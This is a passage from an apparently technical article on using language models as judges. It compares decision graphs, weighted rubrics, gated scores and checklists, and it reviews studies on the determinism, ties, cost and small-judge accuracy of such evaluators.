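However, these earlier outputs came from the agent whose work the judge was grading. In DeepEval's example, the headings come from the evaluation itself and may be wrong. Passing on an earlier judge's opinion is riskier still. Suppose the judge at the root node for the kettle reply answers yes and explains that the refund terms follow the policy. If the next prompt includes that explanation, the next judge may not check the three days. The errors are then no longer independent, because a mistake at the root makes another more likely.

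Guo and colleagues therefore pass on the outputs of earlier steps but not the judge's scores for them, so that later verdicts don't drift towards earlier ones. That seems sensible and fits the halo effect in essay grading, but they don't compare this with a version that passes the scores on. For the shop, it is safer to pass on the reply and a sentence copied from it, without any opinion about them.

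### What "deterministic" covers

A procedure is deterministic if the same input always produces the same output. In February 2025, Ip called the DAG metric "fully deterministic". Confident AI's documentation from that time, *Deep Acyclic Graph*, said that "the more processing you do, the more deterministic your evaluation gets".

Part of the metric is deterministic. The questions, the branches and the points at the end of each path are fixed, so the same sequence of verdicts always gives the same score. The meeting example can only return 0, 0.2, 0.4 or 1.0, so the judge can't give a summary 0.7. With G-Eval, the model also chooses the number. But a model still extracts the headings and answers the questions. The current DeepEval reference page says that a DAG doesn't make every evaluation deterministic, since the outputs of the nodes can vary.

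Adding verdicts can make the result less repeatable. If each verdict has an independent 5% chance of changing on a rerun, at least one of three will change about 14% of the time.

Many evaluators set the judge's temperature, which controls randomness, to 0 so that the model always picks the most probable next token. Even then, the same prompt often produces different text. Willison (2025) quotes an explanation from the company Thinking Machines Lab, which attributes this to providers processing requests from many users in batches whose size depends on how busy the service is. A different batch size can change the order in which the computer adds numbers, and so how it rounds them. When two tokens are almost equally likely, these tiny differences can change which one comes first, and everything the model writes afterwards may be different.

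The two small OpenAI models that Yagubyan (2026) tested were more consistent at temperature 0 than at the default setting, but they still changed some verdicts. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature 0, with the model version unchanged. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9%, mostly on a minority of close comparisons where it changed about 40% of its verdicts.

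*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) reports the largest changes. GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 requests, in both orders, with the model version fixed and the temperature at 0. Repeating the run with an identical setup changed the outcome (win, loss or tie) on 21.2% of the requests. The overall score moved by only about one point because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out, but that doesn't help anyone who grades single replies.

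When GPT-4.1 gave its reasons before its verdict, between 17.7% and 21.2% of outcomes changed on a second run, compared with between 2.0% and 7.0% when it returned only the verdict. This is probably because a longer text has more points where a small difference can change what follows. Explanations also tend to make verdicts more accurate, so an evaluator may have to choose between a more accurate judge and a more consistent one.

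Yorke also found that close calls were the least stable. On requests where the judge had called a tie overall, 43.4% of outcomes changed, compared with about 5% where it had a strong preference. All these studies had judges compare two answers, whereas a question such as whether a summary contains the heading "Conclusion" is rarely a close call. A graph with clear questions should therefore vary less than these figures suggest, but a node that chooses between "Helpful and clear" and "Helpful but unclear" may vary just as much.

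An organisation that runs a model on its own machines can remove this variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that makes the calculations independent of batch size but runs about 34% slower on average.

### The claim about weaker models

Ip also described the metric as "Equally Effective with Weaker LLMs", arguing that small steps are easy enough for less capable models, but the post includes no test of this. No published measurements appear to support the vendor's reliability claims for the DAG metric, including comparisons of its scores with human labels, repeated runs, or tests that replace a strong judge with a weak one.

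The closest evidence comes from a different graph and is mixed. Guo and colleagues found that, given the earlier outputs, GPT-4o caught 89% of failed steps and the smaller GPT-4o-mini caught 83%. GPT-4o-mini with those outputs still caught far more failures than GPT-4o without them, so giving a judge the right material can matter more than its size.

In the 2026 guide, Ip makes the more modest claim that the metric is "more deterministic and traceable", and advises users to compare any judge's results with an expert's pass-or-fail labels. For a graph, the shop should label the correct answer at each node as well as the final result. If the judge is right 80% of the time at the root, no scoring rule further down can correct the errors it makes there.

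## What a graph adds over a weighted average

In a hand-written decision graph, each verdict determines which question comes next, so an early mistake can keep the judge from reaching the questions below it. Alternatively, the judge can answer every item, as on a checklist, and the graph only determines how the program combines the verdicts. The graph can then apply rules that a weighted average can't, such as capping an unsafe response at 2 out of 5.

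### Leaving the rule to the judge

An evaluator could write such a rule into the prompt and let the judge apply it. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested how well models follow a rule like this. They gave six models the correct verdicts on five criteria for two responses. Under the rule, a response wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each response is better on something, the model must answer that the comparison is undetermined. In the prompt, they told the models not to count which response won more criteria.

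All six models got every clear case right. But in the 1,345 cases where the criteria conflicted, they still named a winner 9% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. When a model kept its choice after the two responses swapped places, it had always chosen the response that won on more criteria, even though deciding by majority count was forbidden.

The problem almost disappeared when judges reasoned before answering. Three models with reasoning switched on, including the small Qwen3-8B, broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgements. Moving the rule into code therefore helps most when judges answer without reasoning, which is also the cheapest way to run a small model.

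### From a written rubric to a program

In *Graph-Structured Rubrics*, Chen, Mu and colleagues (2026) have a language model turn the rubric into a graph, which ordinary code then runs:

1. The model reads the request, the rubric and any reference material, but not the responses. It builds a graph from a fixed catalogue of parts. Criterion nodes hold the questions for the judge, and operator nodes combine the judgements.
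2. A validator checks that the graph has no loops, that every node leads to a single final node, and that each operator receives the right number and type of inputs. A cap, for example, needs a score and a yes/no flag. If the graph fails, the model gets a list of the errors and tries again, up to a fixed limit.
3. The judge answers each criterion node separately, without seeing its other judgements.
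4. The program runs the operators in order. A transform operator converts a judgement into another form, a reduce operator combines several into one, and a gate caps, masks or vetoes a score when its flag is set.
5. A last step converts the final score into the form the task requires, such as a whole number from 1 to 5 or a choice between two responses.

Because the graph exists before the responses arrive, the model can't adjust the rules to suit a response. But the validator only checks the graph's form, so a graph that caps the wrong score can still pass. Nobody reviewed the graphs in the experiments. Creating a separate graph for each request also adds at least one model call.

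### A safety flag that caps the score

Chen and colleagues describe a rubric covering factuality, completeness and safety. The graph combines the first two scores, and a safety flag, if set, then caps the result. Suppose a response scores 5 for factuality and 4 for completeness but includes a dangerous instruction. The reduce operator averages the two scores to 4.5, and the safety flag caps the final score at 2.

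A weighted average can produce the same 2, but only with a weight that distorts the scores of other responses. If safety is a third score, with 5 for safe and 1 for unsafe, and has weight w, the response gets 4.5(1 − w) + w. This equals 2 when w is 5/7, or about 71%. With that weight, a safe response that is wrong and incomplete gets 3.9.

| Response | Equal weights | 71% weight on safety | Cap at 2 |
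|---|---|---|---|
| Good but unsafe | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Useless but safe | 2.3 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| Good and safe | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.5 |

The order of the operators matters too. If the graph capped factuality at 2 before averaging, the unsafe response would get (2 + 4) / 2 = 3, because its completeness score of 4 would raise the average above the cap.

A gate also gives a single verdict a large effect on the score. If the judge wrongly flags the good, safe response, the response loses 2.5 points with the cap and 1.3 with equal weights. Such mistakes can outnumber correct flags when the problem is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 responses are unsafe, and the judge flags all of them along with 5% of the safe ones. The program then caps the scores of 595 responses, 495 of them safe. The evaluator could have a stronger judge or a person check each flag before the cap applies, which here means reviewing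 about 6% of the responses.

### The same verdicts combined in two ways

Chen and colleagues tested the method on four data sets with reference scores from 1 to 5, using GPT-OSS-120B both to write the graphs and to judge. They also applied a flat weighted rule to the same criterion judgements, so any difference between the last two columns comes from how the judgements are turned into a score. The figures are the percentage of scores that exactly match the reference, averaged over six runs.

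| Data set | One overall score | Flat weighted rule | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiGGen | 41.00 | 41.91 | 44.51 |
| UltraFeedback–TruthfulQA | 43.04 | 44.26 | 50.05 |
| HelpSteer2 | 35.79 | 40.49 | 43.75 |
| SummEval relevance | 24.07 | 32.96 | 33.32 |

The graph beats the flat rule by 2.60, 5.79, 3.26 and 0.36 points. The last gain is too small to mean much, since the graph's results had a standard deviation of 0.45 to 0.84 points between runs.

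The graph does less well on other measures. The flat rule put more scores within one point of the reference on BiGGen and HelpSteer2, and its average error on HelpSteer2 was slightly smaller. On SummEval, the single overall score had a Pearson correlation of 0.454 with the reference, compared with 0.401 for the flat rule and 0.392 for the graph. An evaluator who only wants to rank summaries would do better there without splitting the score.

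Exact agreement can rise without better rankings because it depends on rounding. A score of 3.4 becomes 3 and a score of 3.6 becomes 4, so a small shift in scores can turn many near misses into matches. The graph and the flat rule use different final conversion steps, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of this difference from the effect of the graph's operators. Some of the gain may therefore come from better rounding.

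By contrast, the tree in *From Structure to Validity* was worse than a flat list with the same verdicts at choosing the better of two responses, by 0.60 points with one judge and 1.67 with another, probably because the tree only changed the weights. A tree of weighted averages is still a weighted average, however many levels it has. If an item makes up half of a branch that counts for 40% of the total, the item counts for 20%, and a flat list can give it the same weight. To compute anything other than a weighted average, a graph needs a different operator, such as a gate.

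A tree can still help the judge understand an item. In another test from the same study, researchers edited correct responses to fail known items, and the judge had to find exactly those items. Showing the judge the headings above each item raised the success rate by 0.5 to 4.3 points. Letting it use the headings to skip whole branches lowered the rate by up to 7.5 points.

### Why checklists tie

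Chen and colleagues also compared methods for choosing between two responses, on 2,575 pairs from MT-Bench and 1,147 from RubricBench. The table gives percentages of all pairs, with ties counted as errors.

| Method | MT-Bench: correct | MT-Bench: tied | RubricBench: correct | RubricBench: tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TICK | 54.1 | 34.7 | 69.0 | 19.8 |
| CheckEval | 65.3 | 22.7 | 70.5 | 19.6 |
| OpenRubrics | 79.9 | 0 | 83.4 | 0 |
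| Graph | 80.6 | 0 | 83.6 | 0 |

The large gap between the graph and the two checklist methods, TICK and CheckEval, comes mostly from ties. When the checklists picked a response, they were right 84% to 89% of the time, compared with 81% to 84% for the graph. That comparison is also unfair, because the pairs the checklists left tied were probably harder. If a coin toss had settled every tie, CheckEval would have reached about 77% on MT-Bench and 80% on RubricBench. To match the graph, it would need a follow-up question that settled about two-thirds of the ties correctly. OpenRubrics, which doesn't tie, was only 0.77 and 0.27 points behind the graph.

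Ties are frequent because equally weighted yes/no items allow few different scores. If two responses each have an independent 0.8 chance of passing each item, they get the same total 32% of the time with five items, 22% with ten and 16% with twenty. Better responses tie more often because their scores cluster near the maximum. With a 0.9 chance of passing each item, two responses tie on a five-item list 46% of the time.

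Unequal weights make ties less likely. The manager's weights of 35, 30, 15, 10 and 10 allow 19 different totals, compared with six for equal weights, but *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* notes that existing rubric judges usually weight all items equally. Using probabilities or graded judgements instead of yes/no answers reduces ties further.

Some ties are correct, though, and the pairs that need an extra rule tend to be the ones where a decision is least reliable. Pan and colleagues applied their rule to people's own scores for pairs of chatbots on four criteria. Choosing a winner only when it was worse on nothing settled 78.0% of comparisons, and 0.9% of these choices contradicted the person's overall preference. They then allowed each criterion a weight between 20% and 40%, and chose a winner whenever every such weighting favoured the same chatbot. This settled another 2.5% of comparisons,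 but 3.9% of the new choices were wrong. (Both error rates leave out cases where the person had no overall preference.)

### A different judge and the same wrong verdicts

The graph's advantage depends on the judge model. On HelpSteer2, with GPT-OSS-120B, the graph beat the strongest other method by 4.78 points in exact agreement. That method was modelled on Prometheus, an earlier judge that scores responses against a written rubric. The gain was only 0.25 points with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and the graph was 1.04 points worse with GLM-4.7, although it placed more scores within one point of the reference with both of these models. Because Chen and colleagues used the same model to write the graphs and to judge, the smaller gain and the loss could come from worse graphs, worse verdicts or both.

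No fixed rule can recover information that the verdicts don't contain. Suppose one reply promises a refund in three working days and another in ten, and the judge marks both as giving the time in the policy. If all their other verdicts match, any fixed rule will give them the same score. The shop could cap the score of every reply with a wrong refund time at 40%, but the kettle reply would keep its 80% because the judge marked its refund time as correct.

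A second experiment by Pan and colleagues shows how much the inputs matter when the rule runs perfectly. Four people compared pairs of responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and each also gave an overall preference. When the rule used a person's own judgements on the three criteria, it contradicted that person's preference in 16 of 2,707 comparisons, or 0.6%. When the same rule used the average judgements of the other three people, it contradicted the preference in 780, or 28.8%. The other three may have valued different things, so their judgements weren't necessarily wrong.

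Strong judges have the same problem. GPT-6.1-sol applied the rule correctly to its own judgements of the responses, but named a winner in 16 of 45 judgements on pairs where all four people found a conflict.

### When one item depends on another

A reply might refuse the refund but mention that refunds take ten working days. It would pass the item about refund time, although that information is useless to a customer who isn't getting a refund. Three benchmarks with structured scoring handle such cases differently.

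*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers, which it divides into 8,316 yes/no requirements with the help of the papers' authors. The requirements form trees, and each parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores. This makes weights easier to set, because if the results at the top of a tree have equal weights, one divided into 100 requirements counts the same as one divided into five.

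A failed requirement usually has no effect on later ones. One exception is that a submission without a script to reproduce the results gets zero on every item about running the code or matching the paper's results. The order of the items suggests which depend on which, but the rubric doesn't record these links. Starace and colleagues propose dependency graphs as an improvement.

They also compared several judges with human grades on attempts to reproduce five papers. Random guessing gives an F1 of 0.49.

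| Judge | F1 | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 0.78 | $72 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |

The weakest judge was only ten points above guessing, even with the work divided into thousands of narrow requirements. An expert could check each one in under 15 minutes, but the judge still had to find the evidence in a large collection of code. A coarser tree may suit a good judge better. In a preliminary test on one submission, o3-mini graded whole branches below the third level instead of single items. This cut the cost to a tenth and changed the score only slightly, though the method worked badly in some other cases.

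*Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024) introduced ComplexBench, which scores an item "no" if any item it depends on fails. One instruction asks for a description of a painting, in English if it shows an animal and otherwise in Chinese. The Mona Lisa shows no animal, so a response in English fails every item on the Chinese branch. A program applies this rule after the judge has answered every item separately.

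The rule brought the scores closer to human choices. On 500 pairs of responses, where people could also declare a tie, agreement was 61.4% with the rule, 57.4% without it and 51.2% when the judge gave one overall score. The gain from the rule was only 20 pairs, so its size is uncertain. On single items, GPT-4 agreed with people 85.6% of the time. Agreement rose to 87.8% when GPT-4 extracted the relevant text and code then checked properties such as length.

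*Mind2Web 2* (2025) tests AI systems on long web searches and uses stricter gates. Its rubric trees contain critical and non-critical items. If any critical item fails, its parent gets zero. If all critical items pass, the parent gets the average of the non-critical ones, or 1 if there are none. Some items also form a sequence, in which a failure stops the rest. For example, a system that has to find a paper and then its first author's email address gets no credit for the address if the paper is wrong.

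In the kettle example, the shop could make the refund amount and the refund time critical. The reply should then get 0 because it fails the refund time item. But the judge wrongly passes that item, so the reply gets the average of the other three, or 67%. The same mistake added only 20 points on the original checklist. The rule also gives no credit for passing critical items, so a reply that passed both but failed the other three would still get 0.

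Gates this strict need very accurate verdicts, and *Mind2Web 2* reports an accuracy of 99.03%. A person checked 720 verdicts from 15 tasks and disagreed with 35. On review, 27 of the disagreements were the person's mistakes, one came from conflicting sources, and seven were errors in the automatic evaluation, four of them caused by text hidden in collapsed parts of web pages. The review would have missed any mistake that the person and the judge both made. At this error rate, about 28% of tasks would still contain at least one wrong verdict, assuming independent errors and the average of 34 yes/no items per task.

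This accuracy took a lot of work. The judge, o4-mini, could check the cited web pages, and people refined the scoring program for each task. Building the 130 tasks and their programs took over 1,000 hours.

With a less accurate judge, a softer gate may work better. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, reduce the credit for an item when its prerequisite is doubtful. If p is the judge's probability that the item passes and q is the probability that its prerequisite holds, the item counts as

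p · (q + (1 − q) · λ).

The factor λ is the share of credit an item keeps if its prerequisite fails, and it is 0.2 for a strong dependency. If p is 0.9 and q falls from 0.55 to 0.45, the item's value falls from 0.58 to 0.50. With a hard gate at 0.5, the same change in q would drop the value from 0.9 to 0.

Lv and colleagues used such scores to train two small models, with Qwen3-8B as the judge. A larger judge then graded the trained models on medical, writing and legal tasks.

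| Rule used in training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Flat weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gates | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Soft gates | 72.6 | 73.9 |

These scores measure how well the models learned, not how closely the judge agreed with people. But a separate check on 300 human-labelled cases suggests why hard gates did worse than ignoring the dependencies. When people said the prerequisite was met, hard gates kept only 23% of the credit the dependent items had earned, while soft gates kept 65%.

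## Small judges given a checklist

No scoring rule can correct a judge's wrong verdicts, so a checklist helps a small judge only if it answers narrow questions better than it grades whole responses. In *RocketEval*, Wei, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested this on 13 small models, from Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 0.5 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training), to Mistral-Nemo, which has 12 billion. When GPT-4o wrote the checklists, Gemma-2-2B ranked 12 chatbots almost as well as GPT-4o did.

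### Where small judges go wrong

Wei and colleagues first looked for the weak point in holistic scoring. On WildBench, a set of 1,024 real user requests, they had each judge score responses without any analysis, after writing its own analysis, and after reading an analysis by GPT-4o. They then converted the scores into wins, losses and ties between pairs of responses. The table shows the percentage of results that matched GPT-4o's.

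| Judge | GPT-4o's analysis | Own analysis | No analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 70.3 | 36.4 | 40.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 76.6 | 45.0 | 43.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 74.0 | 48.4 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2-72B | 74.0 | 61.4 | 61.0 |

Writing their own analysis barely helped the judges, and it made Qwen2-1.5B worse. Reading GPT-4o's analysis raised every judge to at least 70%, partly because the judge had just read GPT-4o's opinion of the response. Agreement with Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a fairer measure, and it shows that Qwen2-1.5B could turn a good analysis into a score but couldn't write one. Qwen2-1.5B matched Claude's results 36.4% of the time with its own analysis and 58.2% with GPT-4o's, close to the 60.7% that GPT-4o itself achieved.

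To find out why, the researchers had the judges answer yes or no to each WildBench checklist item several times. Over three attempts, Qwen2-1.5B gave mixed answers on more than half of the items, compared with the 75% expected from tossing a coin.

They also put the items into one conversation and filled in the earlier answers themselves, once with all yes and once with all no. The judge's answer to the next item often depended on which version it saw. This happened more often in longer conversations and with smaller models. When a small judge writes its own analysis, an early mistake can probably influence the rest in the same way.

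### How RocketEval works

RocketEval leaves the analysis to a strong model and gives the small one a series of separate questions:

1. GPT-4o reads the request, any earlier conversation and a reference response, and writes 5 to 10 yes/no items. It does this once per request.
2. The small judge answers each item in a separate call, so it can't see its earlier answers.
3. The program takes the judge's probability of "yes" for each item instead of the bare verdict, and averages these probabilities.
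4. If people or a strong model have already scored some responses to the request, the program can also train a predictor on those scores.

The predictor in the last step is a large set of randomised decision trees, which learn how the item probabilities relate to the known scores. The final score is

(1 − α) · average + α · prediction.

The weight α is 1 when the known scores are spread evenly over the scale, and it falls towards 0 as they bunch together. If every chatbot does equally well on a request, it is hard to tell from the scores which items matter.

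In one example, a user asks for the stresses in a pressurised cylinder. GPT-4o wrote seven checklist items, each of which would have a weight of about 0.14 if all were weighted equally. After training, the item on radial stress had a weight of 0.296, while the item on the inner radius, which is just half the diameter, had 0.069.

### Agreement on single pairs

The stricter of the two main tests uses human verdicts on pairs of responses from MT-Bench. People could choose either response or declare a tie, so random guessing matches them a third of the time. For a selection of the 13 judges, the table gives the percentage of pairs on which each judge agreed with people. The fixed list has six general questions on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail. None of these results use the trained predictor.

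| Judge | Overall score | Fixed list | RocketEval, bare verdicts | RocketEval, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 57.8 | 53.1 | 62.6 | 63.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.6 | 46.9 | 57.5 | 63.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.3 | 42.8 | 47.4 | 58.8 |
| Qwen2-7B | 54.7 | 42.1 | 49.3 | 58.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 37.9 | 43.9 | 49.6 | 57.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.1 | 46.5 | 46.3 | 60.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.6 | 36.5 | 23.4 | 33.6 |

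All 13 small judges did better with the full method than with an overall score. Gemma-2-2B gained 20 points, closing about 70% of its gap to GPT-4o, which reached 66.6% with overall scores. Llama-3-8B came within a point of 64.7%, the rate at which people agreed with one another.

Llama-3.2-1B barely improved and still did about as well as guessing. Size alone doesn't explain this, because Qwen2.5-0.5B, with about half as many parameters, reached 54.3%. The trained predictor raised Llama-3.2-1B to 41.9%, but it lowered agreement for eight of the 13 judges.

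The table also shows that the gains depend partly on using probabilities. With bare verdicts, Gemma-2-2B's gain over its overall score fell from 20 points to 12, and Llama-3-8B's from 8 to 2. Four of the 13 judges, including both 7B models in the table, did worse with bare verdicts than with an overall score.

Ties probably explain much of this. Small judges' overall scores cluster around a few values, so they often tie, as do equally weighted checklists. A tie counts as an error whenever people preferred one response. Averaging probabilities almost never produces a tie. An evaluator can also weight each possible overall score by its probability and average the results, but Wei and colleagues used probabilities only for the checklists. Some of RocketEval's lead may therefore come from finer scores rather than better judgement.

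The fixed list also splits the judgement, but its questions are the same for every request. Compared with an overall score, it lowered agreement for six judges and raised it for seven. The lists that GPT-4o wrote for each request did better than the fixed list with 12 of the 13 judges, often by more than ten points. The content of the questions therefore matters a lot, and splitting the judgement is not enough by itself.

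### What the strong model hands over

GPT-4o's instructions tell it to put key content into the items, including "correct counts and values". In one example in *RocketEval*, a user asks for the date 15 days after Christmas 2024, and one checklist item is whether the response includes the answer "Jan 9 2025". A judge that can't count the days correctly can still look for that date. The items for the pressurised cylinder likewise give the radial stress as −5 MPa and the tangential stress as 375 MPa.

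In that case, GPT-4o has already solved the problem, and the small judge only compares a response with the solution. Wei and colleagues describe the items as a way to distil a strong model's knowledge for weak judges. The shop's manager also supplied the answer by writing "ten working days" into the item about the refund time. Gemma-2-2B's 57.9% is therefore a joint result of GPT-4o and Gemma.

The arrangement also passes GPT-4o's mistakes on to the judge. If GPT-4o had counted wrongly and written "Jan 8 2025" into the item, a judge that applied the item correctly would have rejected every correct response. Using several small judges wouldn't help, because they would all receive the same item.

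But the extra information can't explain the whole gain. In the MT-Bench test, the prompt for overall scores included a reference answer, and the smallest judges still did no better than chance. Small judges seem to need the information in a form they can use directly, such as a question about one date.

None of the large judges in RocketEval's experiments used its checklists. GPT-4o might have improved with them too, leaving the small judges still behind. On RubricBench, GPT-4o-mini stayed well behind the other judges even though all of them received the same expert items.

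### Ranking whole systems

For the second main test, Wei and colleagues ranked 12 chatbots on WildBench and compared the ranking with Chatbot Arena's, which is based on human votes. The table shows Spearman correlations with the Arena ranking, again without the trained predictor.

| Judge | Own analysis, then score | Score only | RocketEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.979 | not tested | not tested |
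| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 0.956 | 0.909 | 0.986 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.923 | 0.944 | 0.979 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.909 | 0.727 | 0.895 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.895 | 0.699 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.839 | 0.951 | 0.944 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.797 | 0.951 | 0.944 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.818 | 0.888 | 0.965 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.133 | 0.182 | −0.357 |

These numbers look more precise than they are. With 12 systems and no ties, the correlation is

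1 − D/286,

where D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. GPT-4o's 0.979 corresponds to D = 6, and Gemma's 0.965 to D = 10. Starting from the correct order, swapping two neighbours adds 2 to D, so Gemma's ranking is worse by about two such swaps.

Both 3B judges ranked the chatbots slightly better with a plain overall score than with the checklist, 0.951 against 0.944. That difference amounts to a single swap in the ranking, so it isn't evidence that checklists hurt these judges. But the one-digit score takes little compute and ranked the chatbots about as well. The two 7B judges also did slightly better with an ordinary analysis and score than with RocketEval.

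The test is fairly easy because the researchers chose chatbots with clearly different Arena ratings, from GPT-4 Turbo down to Gemma-2B, and averaged each chatbot's score over 1,024 requests, so many errors on single responses cancel out. Using probabilities made almost no difference, and Gemma's correlation was 0.965 with or without them. This fits the idea that probabilities mainly prevent ties on single pairs.

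Llama-3.2-1B's negative correlation means that it tended to rank worse chatbots higher. On Arena-Hard, its correlation was −0.727, where −1 would be a complete reversal. The trained predictor raised the correlation to 0.846 on WildBench and 0.979 on Arena-Hard. A judge that regularly prefers the worse response is still useful if its preferences are reversed, but labelled examples are needed to discover that.

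In a larger test with the trained predictor, Wei and colleagues combined three judge models with 2B or 3B parameters to rank 50 chatbots on Arena-Hard. GPT-4o supplied the training labels. The ranking was fairly close to the human one, but the largest errors all involved chatbots from the Llama family, so combining the judges evidently didn't remove a bias they shared.

The second problem in the diagnosis, earlier answers swaying later ones, mattered less than expected. For most judges, seeing their earlier answers while working through a list changed their agreement with people by three points or less. Wei and colleagues still prefer separate calls, partly because they can run in parallel.

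### What the method costs

The cost depends mainly on how often an evaluator can reuse the checklists. In the table, one run means grading one chatbot's responses to all 1,024 WildBench requests. The two small judges ran on a rented graphics card at $0.36 an hour, and the GPT-4o figures use OpenAI's prices from when the study appeared.

| Method | 10 runs | 100 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
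| GPT-4o, overall score | $34.00 | $340 | $3,400 |
| GPT-4o-mini, overall score | $2.00 | $20 | $200 |
| RocketEval with Llama-3-8B | $3.55 | $9.72 | $71.40 |
| RocketEval with Gemma-2-2B | $3.12 | $5.35 | $27.70 |

Writing the checklists has a one-time cost of $2.87. Each run with Gemma then costs about 2.5 cents, compared with $3.40 for GPT-4o. The method saves only about 15% on a single run, but over 1,000 runs it is more than 100 times cheaper than GPT-4o.

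GPT-4o-mini needs no checklists and costs $0.20 per run, so it is cheaper than RocketEval with Gemma for up to 16 runs. The published results don't show how well GPT-4o-mini judges on this benchmark, so its value for money is unknown.

A developer who tests hundreds of versions of a chatbot on the same requests can therefore save a lot. The shop would save little if it used a new checklist for every customer's message, and would do better to reuse checklists that contain its own rules.

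### A less favourable result

Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, found much smaller benefits. They tested eight judges: GPT-4o, three open models with 24B to 32B parameters, and four with 7B to 9B. GPT-4o wrote the checklists in six ways:

- from a basic prompt that asks for precise yes/no questions
- from a prompt that also asks it to consider the expected answer
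- with half as many items as the basic list
- with one and a half times as many items
- by rating and revising the basic list
- with the prompt from TICK, without its examples

The judges compared 885 pairs of responses from LLMBar, a benchmark that includes pairs designed to mislead them. They also scored 250 responses from InFoBench on a scale from 1 to 5. Each judge repeated every judgement ten times. The researchers took the majority verdict for pairs and the rounded average for scores, and compared these with human labels.

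On the pairs, every kind of checklist was better than none for six of the eight judges, but the small judges gained only slightly. On the InFoBench scores, the results depended on the kind of list, and the basic checklist was the worst option for four judges, worse than no list. The best kind of list also varied from judge to judge, so an evaluator can't simply copy a method that worked with another model.

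Furuhashi and colleagues then tried adding a checklist only where a judge seemed unsure, meaning that its ten judgements without a checklist differed by more than a set amount. They tested 48 combinations of eight judges and six kinds of checklist. This selective use significantly improved results for 20 combinations in pairwise comparisons and for none in scoring.

In the pairwise comparisons, a judge's size didn't predict whether it benefited from checklists. Using checklists selectively helped Gemma-2-9B and GPT-4o, the strongest judge, with all six kinds, and Qwen2.5-7B with five. It didn't significantly help Llama-3.1-8B or Ministral-8B with any.

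### Who makes the final decision

The two studies use the checklist differently. In RocketEval, the program calculates the score from the answers. In the experiments by Furuhashi and colleagues, the judge marks each item yes, no or "n/a" and gives the final result in the same call. That result doesn't have to follow from the marks, so a judge could mark the refund time in the kettle reply as wrong and still award 5 out of 5 for its friendly tone.

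Some of RocketEval's results support this explanation. On two of its benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, the judges that produced an overall score themselves also had a GPT-4o checklist in the prompt. The table compares their ranking correlations with those of RocketEval without its trained predictor.

| Judge | AlpacaEval: judge decides | AlpacaEval: program decides | Arena-Hard: judge decides | Arena-Hard: program decides |
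|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.818 | 0.986 | 0.692 | 0.986 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 0.762 | 0.937 | 0.958 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.895 | 0.916 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 0.958 | 0.951 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Gemma-2-2B ranked the systems much better when the program calculated the score, but this made little or no difference for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-Nemo. Furuhashi and colleagues tested only judges with at least 7B parameters, which may also partly explain the weak effect.

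Two other differences could matter. Ten repeated judgements already remove much of the random variation in a small judge's verdicts, so a checklist has less to improve. RocketEval's checklist writer was given a reference response and told to include correct values, while only one of the six prompts in the later study mentions expected answers. That prompt produced items such as whether a response correctly simplifies a derivative to 4x + 5, and its checklists were the best for GPT-4o on both data sets.

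Neither study changes only the final step, so the question remains open. Testing it on the InFoBench scores would take little work, because the judges have already marked every item. A program could add up those marks and compare the totals with the judges' own final scores.

### Good questions with bad effects

A checklist can also make a small judge worse even when its questions are reasonable. Furuhashi and colleagues took checklists that had moved Qwen2.5-7B's scores away from the human ones and removed one item at a time. On LLMBar, removing an item improved agreement with people in 42% of cases, usually by very little. They read about 200 of the most harmful items from both data sets and judged over 85% of them usable.

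They take this as a sign that human grading is inconsistent, and the experts' overall scores on InFoBench did agree only moderately. But the same result would appear if a small judge answered a fair question wrongly. The experiment measures only how each item changes the final score, so it can't separate the two explanations.

In one case, the task was to identify the programming language of a line of code containing "printf". To pass both checklist items, a response had to recognise that function as characteristic of C and recognise the style of the conditional statement. A response that only names C does what the user wanted but fails both items. Qwen2.5-7B's score was further from the human score with this checklist than without it.

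### Judges that agree and judges that are right

*CheckEval* reports that agreement between judges rose by an average of 0.45 across 12 models. People wrote the checklist questions about general qualities such as fluency, so the questions didn't give the judges answers to particular requests.

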